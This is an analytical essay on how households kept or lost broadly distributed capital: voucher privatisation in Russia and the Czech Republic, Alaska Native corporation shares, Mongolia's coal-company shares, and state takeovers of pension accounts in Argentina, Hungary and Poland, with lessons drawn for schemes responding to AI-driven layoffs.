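Selling a voucher wasn't always worse than investing it in a fund, because many unlicensed funds collapsed and their directors disappeared with the money. Even the surviving funds bought little. Galbithink's *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* says that about 500 active funds collected 23.2% of all vouchers, but their share of the privatised companies was only roughly 6%.

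The Moscow Times' *Every Mongolian Gains From IPO* (2011) is partly right to trace the oligarchs' wealth to these cheap vouchers, but some of the largest fortunes came from a separate scheme called loans for shares. In late 1995 the government was short of money and borrowed from a few banks, using its shares in about a dozen large companies as collateral. The banks often ran the auctions for these loans and won them too. When the government didn't repay, they kept control of the shares. A bank controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky got 45% of the oil company Yukos this way for $159 million. These shares belonged to the state, so a ban on selling vouchers would not have kept them from the banks.

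Small shareholders could also lose out without selling. The Moscow Times' *Praise for the Voucher* celebrated Russia's 40 million new shareholders and named the oil producer Yuganskneftegaz among the "gems" they had bought. Yukos, which controlled the company by 1999, pushed through plans to issue huge numbers of new shares to obscure offshore firms, which would have diluted the outside shareholders' stakes to almost nothing. By 2003 about two dozen business groups accounted for more than a third of Russia's industrial sales.

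### How Czech funds gathered the shares

Czechs paid about a week's average wage for a booklet of 1,000 points, which they used between 1992 and 1994 to bid for shares in more than 1,600 companies. Some 8 million of the country's 10.4 million people took part, according to IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996). The government set a price in points for each company's shares. If people wanted more shares than the government had, it raised the price and held another round. In the first wave, a booklet bought shares with an average book value of very roughly 30,000 korunas, or $1,000, though many of the shares later traded for much less.

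People could not sell their points, but they could hand them to an investment fund, and most did. The best-known fund manager, Viktor Kožený, promised investors at least ten times their money after a year and a day. By 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of the shares on the Prague Stock Exchange. Banks ran many of the largest funds, and the state still owned large stakes in the banks. Transitions Online's *Economic Crime* therefore questions whether the companies were really private.

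The funds' managers had little reason to improve the companies and good reasons to strip their assets. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a factory and pays its manager a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's value. If the manager makes the factory worth 10 million korunas more, the fund gains 2 million and the fee rises by 40,000 a year. If the manager instead gets the factory to sell machines worth 10 million to the manager's own firm for 2 million, the manager makes 8 million. The fund loses 1.6 million, which lowers the fee by only 32,000 a year.

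This kind of theft became so common that economists adopted the Czech term for it, tunnelling. The country had no separate securities regulator until 1998, and small shareholders had weak rights in court. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and a Czech court convicted him of fraud in his absence in 2010.

Ownership kept concentrating after the vouchers had been used. Kočenda and Valachy (2002) found in *Firm Ownership Structures* that concentration rose between 1996 and 1999 among every type of owner except banks. Poland instead gave its citizens shares in specially created funds, and ownership of its companies also concentrated quickly.

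Concentrated ownership may have been good for the companies. Claessens, Djankov and Pohl (1997), in *Ownership and Corporate Governance*, studied more than 700 Czech firms between 1992 and 1995 and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable. One possible reason is that a large owner has less to gain from stripping a company. An owner with a 20% stake who takes 100 korunas from the company gains 80 at the other shareholders' expense, while an owner with a 90% stake gains only 10.

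However, large investors may have picked the better firms. Kočenda's *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* used later data and found that ownership concentration alone didn't explain changes in a firm's performance. A profitable company can also treat its small shareholders badly. In 1997 the Prague exchange removed about 1,300 little-traded companies, which left their small shareholders with almost nowhere to sell. From 2005 an owner with 90% of a company could force the other shareholders to sell.

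### Alaska's shares that nobody can sell

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 extinguished Native claims to most of the state. In return, Congress gave about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations, whose shareholders were Alaska Natives alive on 18 December 1971. There were eventually 13 regional corporations and about 200 village ones, and most shareholders got stock in one of each.

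Shareholders could leave their shares to their heirs but couldn't sell them until the end of 1991. As that date approached, many feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and get the land with them. Congress therefore extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. One objection, in a memo in a White House counsel's file at the Reagan Library, was that the bill took away "rights taken for granted by shareholders of other corporations". President Ronald Reagan signed the bill anyway in early 1988, and no regional corporation has voted to allow sales.

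The ban kept the corporations in Native hands, but it didn't guarantee a profit. *Information on Alaska Native Corporations*, a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that 63 of the corporations surveyed reported a profit for fiscal 1982 and 44 reported a loss. The regional corporation for Alaska Natives living outside the state has been insolvent since 2007.

Dividends vary widely. In 2000 the regional corporation around Anchorage sold a telecommunications investment and paid $50,000 to each holder of 100 shares, well over a year's average pay at the time. Other corporations have gone years without paying a dividend. Many corporations also provide jobs, training and scholarships, which could matter more than a small dividend to someone who is out of work.

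The settlement act spreads some of the luck around. Under section 7(i), a regional corporation shares 70% of its net revenue from timber and minerals among the 12 corporations that received land, in proportion to their original number of shareholders. If R is one corporation's revenue, N is the total number of shareholders and Nⱼ is the number in corporation j, then corporation j receives:

0.7 × R × Nⱼ / N

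A corporation that earns $100 million from a mine and has a tenth of the shareholders keeps $30 million and gets back $7 million of the rest, while the other 11 corporations share $63 million. Much of the money has come from one zinc mine, Red Dog, so without this rule people in regions with no minerals would have received far less. The corporations spent years in court over what counted as revenue before they settled in 1982.

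People born after the cut-off date received nothing unless they inherited shares or a corporation chose to include them. Anchorage Daily News' *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Gatten, who has just ten shares from his mother and can't get one of the homesites his village corporation offers its original shareholders.

Including younger people costs the existing shareholders money. If a corporation with 10,000 shareholders pays out $10 million, each gets $1,000. Adding 10,000 people with equal shares cuts this to $500. Even so, GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations* (2012) reports that shareholders in 5 of the 13 regional corporations had voted to issue shares to people born later.

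### Mongolia's long wait for a dividend

In 2011 the Mongolian government gave each of 2.796 million citizens 536 free shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state coal company (Mongolian Stock Exchange, *536 Shares per Each Mongolian Citizen*, 2011). In 2012 it doubled the allotment to 1,072 shares. At the official value of 933 tugriks (MNT) a share, these were worth about MNT 1 million, which let politicians count that amount towards an election promise of MNT 1.5 million per person (gogo.mn, *Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi to pay dividends within this quarter*).

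Mongolians could sell their shares only to the state, and only when it offered to buy. Just before the 2012 election, elderly people gave up their shares for MNT 1 million. Students could exchange half of theirs for tuition fees, and some people exchanged shares for health insurance. Before the 2016 election, anyone could trade in about a third of their shares for MNT 300,426. By 2020, only 1.08 million people, a third of the population, still had their full 1,072 shares each, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia's Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*.

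Mongolians who kept their shares received no dividend until 2020. Coal prices had fallen, and the company was repaying debts that had partly funded the government's cash handouts. The first dividend was MNT 96,480 ($34), which Sonin.mn's *1072 хувьцаа амилах боломж буюу лаа, луувангаа идэх эрх* (2026) calls lunch money.

Later payments have been larger but erratic. Shareholders got MNT 285,000 before tax from the company's 2023 profits (Oyun-Erdene (2024), in *ETT dividend of 2023 to be transferred to citizens in April*). For 2024 the government announced MNT 350,000, about $100, but split it into instalments because it worried about inflation (Enkhmaa (2024), in *L. Oyun-Erdene*). Profit then fell from MNT 4.5 trillion to 1.1 trillion, and the dividend for 2025 was MNT 63,242 after tax, about $18 (Oyun-Erdene (2026), in *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*).

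So far, the elderly people who sold their shares in 2012 seem to have done better than those who kept them. The sellers received MNT 1 million, worth about $750 at the time. Someone who kept all 1,072 shares has received roughly MNT 900,000 in five dividends, or about $270, assuming around MNT 100,000 for 2022, the one year for which this report has no figure. The shares are officially worth MNT 936 each, or about $290 in all, which brings the total to about $560. That could still change, because the company plans to list on the stock exchange in the first half of 2027 and the prime minister wants to raise the price to MNT 3,000 a share, according to the public broadcaster МҮОНРТ's *Төрийн өмчит компаниудын ногдол ашгийг иргэдэд хүртээх бодлого үр дүнгээ өгч эхэлж* (2026). At that price, the 1,072 shares would be worth over $900.

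Mongolia has found it easier than Alaska to include younger people, because the state had shares left to give. Parliament extended the grant to about a million people who were born or became citizens after April 2012, which raised the citizens' stake to 27% (The UB Post). Heirs waited longer and could only start to inherit shares in June 2026, by which time more than 135,000 shareholders had died (МҮОНРТ's *Ж.Амарсайхан* (2026)).

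The state has kept a large majority of the shares throughout, so it sets the dividend, chooses the managers and can outvote all other shareholders. In December 2022 thousands of people protested in Ulaanbaatar over allegations that officials had stolen coal exports. Share ownership may have helped citizens demand answers. Before the protests, a "1,072 shares" movement had campaigned for open shareholder meetings and detailed accounts.

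### Why did people lose their stakes?

A ban on selling keeps shares in people's names, but it doesn't necessarily give them control or income. Czechs couldn't sell their points but still lost control to the funds within a few years. Mongolians kept a minority stake that the state can always outvote. Such a ban worked best in Alaska, where Native shareholders owned the whole corporation.

The need for cash was probably the strongest reason to sell in Russia, and it persists in Mongolia. When the government asked shareholders in February 2025 how they wanted their dividends, 243,000 of the first 256,000 to respond (95%) chose cash, and 12,000 chose to save the money (gogo.mn (2025)). People in a hurry for cash may have responded first, but the majority is still large. Mongolians who sold at least got the official price, while Russians had to accept whatever a trader would pay. A state that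 promises to buy at a reasonable price can therefore protect people who need money, although Mongolia's politicians timed their offers to win elections.

Information was poor in all four cases. Few Russians could judge a factory's prospects, and Czechs relied on fund managers' advertising. In Mongolia, 2.5 million people owned shares, but only 393 had registered theirs with a broker a few months after the company opened an information centre (gogo.mn). The rest may have had little reason to register, since they couldn't trade their shares.

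In the Czech Republic and Russia, weak protection for minority shareholders did the most damage, because it hurt people who had done nothing wrong. When insiders stripped a company of its assets, its other shareholders were left with nothing, while even people who had sold their shares too cheaply got something for them.

### Would strong courts make a difference?

Tunnelling on the Czech scale would be much harder in a large American listed company. Auditors check the accounts, regulators can investigate, and shareholders can sue directors who sell assets to themselves at a low price. An owner can also look up the share price and sell within minutes, so a laid-off worker who needs to sell $25,000 of listed shares will get about $25,000. A cheap index fund would avoid the Czech problem of managers who control a company and strip its assets, though the fund's managers would still cast the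 votes.

But people who need money will sell their shares even when the price is fair, and courts won't stop them. Mass layoffs could therefore concentrate ownership even in a country with honest markets. Courts also rarely make a company pay a dividend if its founders prefer to reinvest the profits.

Alaska Native corporations show the limits of good courts more directly, because they operate under American law. Congress exempted them from federal securities law. They must send shareholders an annual report, but GAO found little oversight of what they disclose. Radio Canada International's *Review of Alaska Native corporations raises accountability questions* describes the same concern. A government that created special companies or funds to hold citizens' AI shares could easily repeat this mistake. It would do better to apply the ordinary disclosure rules and to reserve shares from the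 start for people not yet born.

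## Which forms of ownership survive a change of government?

A household can lose an asset, or the income from it, in four ways:

- *Seizure.* The government takes the asset, with or without paying for it.
- *Closure.* The government shuts a scheme to newcomers but lets existing owners keep what they have, as Britain did with the Child Trust Fund.
- *A change in the rules.* The household keeps the asset but it earns less, as when Nevada's regulators cut the credit for exported solar power.
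- *Erosion.* Inflation, dilution or obsolescence makes the stake worth less, even though nobody takes it or changes the rules.

Inflation and closure to new participants can cost households as much as seizure, which gets the most attention. If a government fixes a payment at $1,000 a year and prices rise by 3% a year, the payment loses about a quarter of its purchasing power in ten years. Closing a program to new participants is usually the easiest of the three politically, because the people it excludes never had a stake to defend.

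### What American law protects

The US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts normally set this at the market price. Government benefits have much weaker protection. Ephram Nestor, who had immigrated from Bulgaria in 1913, became eligible for a Social Security pension in 1955. The next year, the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and stopped his pension.

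In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress could cut Social Security benefits because workers have no "accrued property rights" in them. Workers pay a tax, but their pensions depend on their earnings records, not on how much tax they paid. Congress had also reserved the right to change or repeal any part of the law. The Constitution forbids cuts that are "patently arbitrary", but few cuts fail that test.

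*Social Security Reform* (Lanza and Nicola, 2014) describes other cuts that the Supreme Court has upheld. One reduced a disability benefit from $330 to $225 a month, and another reduced a retired teacher's annuity from $1,500 to $500 a year. The government can't take back money it has already paid. But Congress probably couldn't protect future benefits by promising never to cut them, because one Congress generally can't bind the next.

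Suppose one household gets $1,000 a year from $25,000 of its own shares, and another gets $1,000 a year from a public fund. The government would have to pay the first household $25,000 to take its shares, but it could end the second household's payments without compensation.

Property law protects the asset but not the income from it. A company can stop paying dividends, a regulator can lower the price of exported solar power, and Congress can raise the tax on either kind of income. Courts rarely treat such changes as takings that require compensation. If the government takes shares after a crash has reduced their value to $10,000, it owes only $10,000.

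### Three governments that took pension savings

Argentina, Hungary and Poland all had compulsory pension accounts in workers' own names, invested in shares and bonds. These accounts come closest to a real test of whether individual title protects households.

Argentina's private pension accounts held $30 billion for 9.5 million people in October 2008, according to PBS's *The Empty ATM* (2008), or about $3,200 each. President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed nationalising them, saying this would protect retirees from the financial crisis. The law took effect seven weeks later. According to a US embassy cable published by WikiLeaks, people had expected a tough fight in Congress, but the Senate passed the law by a wide margin.

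The accounts had lost value before the government took them. In 2001 more than 60% of their money was in public debt, which the government forcibly rescheduled and converted from dollars to pesos (Project Syndicate). In 2008 federal government securities still made up 60% of the assets (Scoop's *Cablegate*). A saver whose account holds mostly government bonds depends on the government to repay them, even before it takes the account.

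Argentines got a claim on the state pension in exchange for their accounts, and by law the pension was to pay at least as much. Argentina's Supreme Court upheld the nationalisation in 2013. Etchichury (2015), in *Propiedad y seguridad social en un fallo de la Corte Suprema argentina*, criticises the ruling for its narrow understanding of property.

Savers who had made voluntary contributions did better. Notife's *AFJP* reports that 375,000 people had voluntary contributions or extra ones that their employers had agreed to make. In December 2014 the court ordered the state to repay a pensioner named Mario Villarreal, and it ruled the same way for more than 50 other people. However, it relied mainly on the government's failure to set up the options that the 2008 law had promised for this money. Fantini's *Breves reflexiones sobre los aportes voluntarios* (2015) points out that the court never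 decided whether Villarreal had owned his contributions. Villarreal had also waited six years, and some lower courts had proposed adding interest well below the rate of inflation.

Hungary kept its private pension funds open but made staying in them unattractive. In late 2010 it redirected workers' contributions to the state, then gave members until 31 January 2011 to choose to keep their accounts. Those who stayed would earn no further state pension, even though their employers still had to pay 24% of their salaries into the state system. Everyone else returned to the state scheme automatically. About 98% of members went back, and the state took over roughly 3 trillion forints (around €11 billion), or a tenth of GDP. It put the money in a new Pension Reform and Debt Reduction Fund.

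In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), a woman who had kept her private pension account complained to the European Court of Human Rights that new rules had in effect expropriated her contributions. The judges unanimously rejected her case. They found that her old contributions were still in her account, that her later ones had earned her a state pension, and that her situation resulted partly from her own choice. By then Hungary had restored state pension rights for people who had kept their accounts. Someone with 10 of 40 working years before the change would get 94% of a full state pension, plus whatever the private account paid. The court didn't have to decide whether it was lawful to pressure the other 98% of account holders to give up their accounts.

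Poland took about half of each pension account in February 2014. The pension funds cancelled 51.5% of every member's units and gave the state assets worth 153.2 billion zlotys (€36.7 billion), according to IPE. That was about 9% of GDP. The state then cancelled the government bonds among these assets, which lowered its official debt, and credited each person's record in the public pension system with the value taken from their account. Its pension promises grew by a similar amount, but official debt figures leave these out.

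New contributions also went to the state unless a member asked within four months to keep paying into a private fund, and the government banned the funds from advertising during that time. In *Wyrok z dnia 4 listopada 2015 r* (2015), Poland's Constitutional Tribunal struck down part of the advertising ban but upheld the transfer. It reasoned that compulsory contributions are public funds, and that the state had changed who managed the money without changing its recorded value. The tribunal didn't examine whether savers had lost economically, because the ombudsman who brought part of the case hadn't argued that they had.

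In all three countries, savers exchanged assets for a promise from the state, which a later parliament can change. Some may end up with better pensions than their accounts would have provided. But individual ownership of the accounts didn't let savers refuse the exchange on reasonable terms.

The Argentine and Polish rulings suggest a risk for universal basic capital. If courts treat compulsory contributions as part of the social security system, they could treat shares given by the government the same way. Families might have a stronger claim to money they add themselves. American courts may protect owners more, since a Trump Account is legally a type of individual retirement account, but a law creating larger accounts should still state that the shares are private property.

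### When savers want the money out

In Chile, savers themselves pressed politicians to let them withdraw money from their pension accounts. The country's compulsory private pensions dated from 1981 and held more than $200 billion before the pandemic. Congress then allowed three withdrawals, which began in July 2020, December 2020 and April 2021. Each time, people could take 10% of their balance or about $1,400, whichever was more, up to $6,200. They didn't have to show that they needed the money.

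During the pandemic, pension savers in Chile withdrew around $50 billion early and left 4.2 million accounts empty (Fuentes, Mitchell and Villatoro, 2023, *Early pension withdrawals in Chile during the pandemic*). Only 3% of members took nothing. Lower-paid workers withdrew a larger fraction of their savings, which suggests that many needed the cash. But a substantial part of the money went into savings accounts that people could draw on at any time, so some savers probably wanted control of their money more than they wanted to spend it. People also withdrew less in regions where the pension system was more popular.

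Chile's Constitutional Court did little to stop withdrawals from pension savings. Legislators had promised that the first withdrawal would be the only one (Americas Quarterly, *Chile’s Risky Pension Withdrawals*). In December 2020 the court rejected a bill for another, ruling that Congress had used powers that belonged to the country's president. The court's own president cast the deciding vote (Universidad Austral de Chile, *La peligrosa y nefasta interpretación del Tribunal Constitucional*). But Chile had already approved a separate law allowing a second withdrawal. When President Sebastián Piñera challenged the bill for a third in April 2021, the court declined to hear the case, and Piñera said he would sign the measure that day (Radio Sol).

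Taxpayers will probably cover most of the cost of Chile's pension withdrawals. Inzunza and Madeira estimate in *The Chilean pension withdrawals and the 2025 reform* that the withdrawals reduced pensions from individual retirement accounts by 21% on average. Retirees' total pension income falls by only 8%, because Chile expanded its public pension in 2022. The extra public spending was projected to equal 79% of the money withdrawn, but a 2025 law that raises contributions lowers that to 62%.

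Chile barred early withdrawals from pension savings for 39 years, then allowed them in the first crisis that hit most households at once. Mass layoffs caused by AI could be another such crisis. A scheme that locks accounts for 20 years would be more likely to survive if its original rules allowed small withdrawals during unemployment, because legislators would have less reason to open every account in a hurry.

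### Why Social Security has lasted

Social Security gives Americans no property rights to their benefits, yet it has survived since 1935 and pays about 70 million people. The average retired worker gets around $2,000 a month. A household would need $600,000 of shares to get that much at a 4% payout rate.

A 1983 law cut Social Security pensions by gradually raising the full retirement age from 65 to 67, which reduces a pension claimed at 65 by about 13%. The change didn't affect anyone already retired, and the first people it did affect turned 65 two decades later.

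Recent official projections show Social Security's retirement trust fund running out in the early 2030s, when payroll taxes would cover a little over three-quarters of benefits. Lanza and Nicola conclude that, unless Congress changed the law, retirees would keep their legal right to full benefits but would have to wait for the unpaid part until the fund had enough money.

Political scientists explain the programme's survival partly through policy feedback, in which a policy changes the politics that later decide its future. A large benefit gives people a reason to defend it and some of the time and money to do so. If the benefit is visible, they notice a cut and know whom to blame. If it is broadly shared, politicians can't easily single out an unpopular group for cuts.

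The best-known evidence comes from Andrea Campbell's *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003). Campbell found that older Americans became more politically active as Social Security grew. Wealthier people are usually more politically active, but poorer pensioners were more active than richer ones on Social Security issues, apparently because they depended more on the program.

Some programmes are much more visible to their users than others. In a 2008 survey by the political scientist Suzanne Mettler, 44% of Social Security recipients said they had never used a government social programme, compared with 64% of people with tax-favoured education savings accounts. Owners who think of an account as entirely their own achievement may not realise that they need to defend the law behind it.

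A program's age also affects whether it survives. In *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994), Paul Pierson argued that Margaret Thatcher's British government could make deep cuts to an earnings-related state pension in 1986 because the scheme had started only in 1978 and few retirees depended on it yet. Trump Accounts will have the same weakness for years because few people will depend on them.

The evidence for policy feedback is weakened by the possibility that programmes survive because they were popular to begin with, and researchers can't randomly give some countries a Social Security system. Oregon, however, held a lottery for access to Medicaid in 2008. Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found in a 2019 paper that Medicaid raised turnout in the 2008 presidential election by about 7%, but they found no effect in later elections through 2010.

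Beneficiaries don't always defend a programme. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged better-off pensioners extra to pay for it. Congress repealed the expansion the following year because so many of them objected. Alaska's dividend is visible and goes to almost everyone, but legislators have still cut it. Its smaller size probably partly explains why it has been less well protected than Social Security. Losing a $1,000 annual dividend is annoying, but losing $24,000 a year in Social Security would leave many retirees unable to pay their bills.

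### How the five forms compare

The ratings below are judgements of how easily each loss could happen and how much it would cost the owners. A dash means there is no clear case, which doesn't make the loss impossible.

| Form | Seizure | Closure | Change in the rules | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooftop solar | — | High: US tax credit ended, 2025 | High: Nevada cut export credits, 2015 | — |
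| Compute | — | — | Medium: China banned cryptocurrency mining, 2021 | High: H100 rents fell 70% from their peak |
| Employer shares | — | Medium: UK halved tax relief on new sales to trusts, 2025 | — | — |
| State-held fund | High: Sweden abolished its wage-earner funds, 1991 | — | High: Alaska's governor halved the dividend, 2016 | Medium: Alaska skipped its inflation transfer, fiscal 2026 |
| Individual account | Medium: Argentina, 2008 | High: UK Child Trust Fund, 2011 | Medium: Hungary redirected contributions, 2010 | Medium: Argentina converted dollar assets to pesos, 2001 |
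| Social Security, for comparison | Low: Nestor's pension, 1956 | — | Medium: retirement age raised, 1983 | Low: prices outran benefits in the 1940s, before automatic increases |

Employer shares look safer here than they are, because their main risk is company failure, which isn't political. Compute has several dashes mainly because household compute schemes are so new.

Individual accounts are safer than a state fund when a government only wants to stop spending. Britain closed the Child Trust Fund to new children but left existing accounts alone, whereas Alaska's governor could halve everyone's dividend with a veto. The advantage is smaller when the government is short of money and the accounts are large enough to help. Argentina, Hungary and Poland each took over private pension assets worth about 9% or 10% of GDP. An account scheme big enough to replace wages would be far larger, so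 a government would be more tempted to take it.

### Would voters still be able to defend any of these?

Pensioners show that people can have political power without working, but that power depends on elections. The bargaining-power argument is that governments will respond less to voters whose work and taxes they no longer need. Policy feedback can't help much if politicians have stopped worrying about losing votes.

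The pension cases suggest that valuable labour isn't enough to protect savings either. Argentines, Hungarians and Poles could vote and strike when their governments took their savings, but most didn't fight hard to keep them. In Poland, the government took half the private funds' assets, and the party that won the 2015 election was even more hostile to the funds. Its leader called them "the biggest fraud of the last 25 years". Chileans had plenty of influence and used it to withdraw their savings.

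If elections stopped mattering, households would probably lose a state fund first, because the government already holds the shares. Individual accounts would last as long as judges could rule against the government and expect it to obey. Solar panels and home computers would be the hardest to take, since officials would have to collect them from millions of houses, but they produce too little to replace a wage.

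A household's best chance of keeping its capital is therefore a scheme that wins defenders while their votes still count. Building that support may take decades. Britain's earnings-related pension was eight years old when Thatcher's government cut it, and a scheme that began in 2027 would reach that age in 2035.
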